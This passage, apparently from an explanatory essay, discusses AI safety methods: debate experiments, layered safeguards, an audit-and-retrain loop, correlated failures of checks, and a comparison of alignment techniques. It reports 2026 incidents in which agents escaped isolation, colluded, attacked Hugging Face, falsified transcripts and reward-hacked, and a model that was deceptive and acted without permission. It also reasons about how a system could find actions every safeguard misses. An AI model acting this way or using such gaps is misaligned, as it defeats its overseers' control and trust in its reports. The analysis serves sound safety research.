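The last row comes from adding the agent's errors to Christiano's low-stakes bound. The total loss over T decisions is then of the order of

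ρk√T + ρε′T,

where k is the delay before retraining. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 decisions. After 100 million decisions they are 100,000 and 1 million. The average loss levels off at 0.01 per decision and never reaches zero, just as a misspecified linear model keeps costing an agent something in every round.

Some failures are all-or-nothing. For example, a debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks true on its own. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. For high-stakes settings they suggest, without much confidence, running debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them.

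### Debates with real judges

Experiments can show whether debate helps particular judges on particular questions. Debate is often compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that judges agree more often with a stronger consultant, so their accuracy falls as the consultant improves. This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In another study, the strongest baseline was to give judges arguments from two separate consultants.

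In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims before and after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultation with one. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while consultation reduced it by 1.3 per cent. After debate, language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

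*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate its effect from what they already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this difference is not evidence of an effect (p = 1.0). As the title indicates, weaker AI judges did not improve in the same way.

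Its result for AI judges is in some tension with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), though the tasks differ. In the 2026 paper, a weak model judges a stronger model's answer to set the stronger model's training reward, and in the debate condition the judge also sees a critic's position or argument. The paper also summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which compared four oversight games at the same skill gap between overseer and overseen system. Debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

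*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines judges' weaknesses using scripted debates in which the style of argument can change but the evidence, position and conclusion of each turn stay fixed. If style alone changes a verdict, the judge's error is systematic, and the safety case has no bound on systematic errors.

These results concern average accuracy, so they can't rule out that some dishonest argument would succeed. Buhl and colleagues note that most experiments before their sketch used simple protocols with few levels of subclaims, which leave a dishonest debater little room to hide one false step among many sound ones.

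## Layers of safeguards without a guarantee

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never do serious harm, but developers are already training and selling such models. They rely on *defence in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that one can stop a failure that another misses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among the company's core principles. Defence in depth puts no limit on the harm if every safeguard fails at once, which is more likely when the safeguards fail in the same circumstances.

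### Catching failures and retraining

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, argues that developers can probably manage early human-level AI systems without first understanding alignment in depth. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The author thinks it could take many years to learn to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed, and that competition and weak regulation will not let developers wait that long. The essay proposes a loop:

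1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with existing methods, such as human feedback.
2. At several points during this training, they audit the model in many ways at once.
3. If an audit finds a sign of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, for example in the training data or logs.
4. They go back to a version of the model from before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
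5. Once they see no more warning signs, they release the model and keep monitoring it. If a serious sign appears, they return to step 3.

In the audits, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and use prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Developers also use interpretability tools to look for hidden aims in the model's internal activity. The author does not consider any single check reliable enough on its own, but expects about half a dozen good ones together to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early system.

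To evade all the safeguards, a system would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its internal activity or written reasoning, while testers manipulate its inputs and internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities from tests while people regularly check samples of its work. The author thinks this is beyond a system of roughly human ability.

Anthropic went through a small version of the loop with its model Claude 3.7. It found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks when it tested partly trained versions, and it reduced the problem by changing the training. Some reward hacking remained, but Anthropic judged the model worth releasing overall.

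The proposal assumes that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model passing all the checks is very likely to be aligned. The author is not certain of either claim.

A model that passes its audits after many rounds of training may be less likely to be aligned than one that passes after a few. Suppose the audits miss 2 per cent of misaligned models, never reject an aligned one, and stay equally effective with repeated use. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers need about two attempts on average, and the model that passes is 98 per cent likely to be aligned. If one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, they need about 34 attempts on average, and the model that passes is 34 per cent likely to be aligned.

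The author thinks that excellent versions of all the checks might withstand thousands of rounds, but that two or three checks could fail after a handful. In the same simple mathematical model, if developers need a thousand attempts on average to produce an aligned model, the audits can miss only about one misaligned model in 100,000 for the model that passes to be 99 per cent likely to be aligned. The audits may also become less effective in practice, because some changes to the training will hide a problem instead of removing it. Christiano gave the stricter advice that such a finding should be treated as a near miss.

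The essay acknowledges other limits. A behavioural test may not distinguish a mistake from deliberate misconduct, so experts have to judge which warning signs matter. Each round may waste much of an expensive training run, and the plan works only if competitors and regulators give developers the time. The essay recommends that researchers who know all the checks build misaligned models designed to pass them. The checks need improving if such a model gets through, but even if none does, this is only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible.

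The author also expects both claims to start failing once systems are much better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety. By then, early systems may be able to do much of the research needed to find better methods.

### How much several checks miss together

Suppose each of three checks misses 10 per cent of failures. If they miss failures independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If they always miss the same failures, 10 per cent still get past all three.

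In an intermediate case, 2 per cent of failures are of a kind that every check misses, such as failures that occur only after a certain date. The checks miss the remaining failures independently, at a rate of about 8.2 per cent each, so each still misses 10 per cent overall. Together they miss

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205,

or 2.05 per cent of failures. This is about 20 times the figure for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the shared blind spot. The table also gives the results for six checks.

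| Failures that every check misses (%) | Missed by three checks together (%) | Missed by six checks together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the 2 per cent case, a fourth check with the same blind spot would lower the combined rate only from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent. A check that missed half of all failures, but independently of the other three, would lower it to 1.03 per cent. Developers can't tell which row applies to their system by testing the checks one at a time, because each check misses 10 per cent of failures in every row.

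### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far alignment techniques share the conditions in which they may fail. They compared seven techniques. Three of them are RLHF, debate and iterated amplification. The others are:

- RLAIF, in which an AI model gives the feedback, following principles that people have written.
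- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- Representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They considered seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
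- **Ability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Spread:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Judging:** evaluating work is not much easier than doing it.
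- **Generalisation:** a model draws dangerous lessons from alignment training.

In the table, a cross means the technique may fail under that condition, a dash means it should not fail, and a question mark means the answer is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Ability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
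| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

Adding RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation to current training takes few extra resources, but these techniques share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses but would require many more resources. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that relying only on the low-resource techniques carries a high risk. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only weakness the two clearly share.

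The table's entries are judgements based on the literature, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

One judgement behind the recommended combination is also open to doubt. Dung and Mai judge that deception would not make debate fail, based on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem on doubly-efficient debate. But a deceptive model might hold back good arguments during training, which would break an assumption of the safety case based on debate. Deception would then be a second weakness that debate shares with representation engineering.

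The comparison can suggest where to look for shared blind spots, but a cross means only that failure is reasonably possible. Two crosses in the same column don't imply that both techniques would fail on the same occasion. Estimating their combined failure rate would require knowing how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which the bumpers proposal mainly relies on.

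### A failure of isolation

In July 2026 a safeguard failed while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test ran many AI agents at once, and OpenAI assumed that they were isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then went beyond their tasks and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

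METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The incident therefore affected both the agents' isolation and the records people would use to find out what the agents had done.

METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. If so, pursuing a high score, as in reward hacking, was enough for the agents to get past the safeguard without a long-term plan against their developers.

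The investigation had limits. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in all, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity. One incident can't show how often isolation fails, but it refutes the assumption that isolation would hold in that evaluation.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

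### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation would ideally be a full safety case. The company treats that as a goal to work towards, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability, making it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

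Safety cases normally concern whether a system is safe to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), but OpenAI would require one earlier, before training continues. This might matter because the agents in the July incident did their damage during a test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

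OpenAI's guidelines require evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the company would review it. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, and the company must have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery could invalidate the safety case.

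Under these rules, permission to train depends on stated assumptions, much as a theorem depends on its conditions. Unlike a theorem, a safety case of this kind doesn't establish how much harm can follow if the assumptions hold, and reviewers can approve one with a mistake they all missed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be far better than current practice.

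### Searching for gaps and correcting failures

The main objection to layered safeguards is that a system can search for actions that every layer misses. Suppose a system can choose among a million harmful actions, and three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of them. About 1,000 actions then get past all three. If the system picked at random, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, but if it could identify the actions that all three checks miss, it would succeed every time. Six such checks would leave only about one action, but that would still be enough for a system that could find it.

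Such a system may also face fewer safeguards than the full list suggests, because OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when a model's alignment is less certain, the company depends more on isolation and monitoring.

Defenders of the layered approach can reply that current systems lack information about where the gaps are and can't search for them freely. In the example, a system that has to find a gap by trial and error is caught 999 times in 1,000, and developers can then stop and retrain it.

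OpenAI's reports give this reply some support. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet despite the company's restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

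OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company hopes to train the same base model again, much as the bumpers proposal recommends.

OpenAI also ran its new monitoring system on the recorded activity from the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to the same events, and recorded agents can't adapt to being watched. A list of failures that the monitoring caught also can't show how many it missed.

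The July incident weakens the reply in another way, because the agents shared what they learned. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. If a thousand agents each try one action that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing every check, one will succeed on average. Agents still running could then copy that action unless developers act first. The reply therefore depends on both fast monitoring and effective isolation.

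The reply is convincing only if developers notice failures quickly and can repair the damage, which is close to Christiano's low-stakes condition. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was able to investigate, pause training and strengthen its safeguards. But a more capable system might cause an irreversible failure before anyone had seen a milder one.

A limit on AI ability would keep developers in the range where testing and correction are most likely to work. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and the limits could change as safeguards improve. The proposal depends on rival companies agreeing to it, and OpenAI cited the competitive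 disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.
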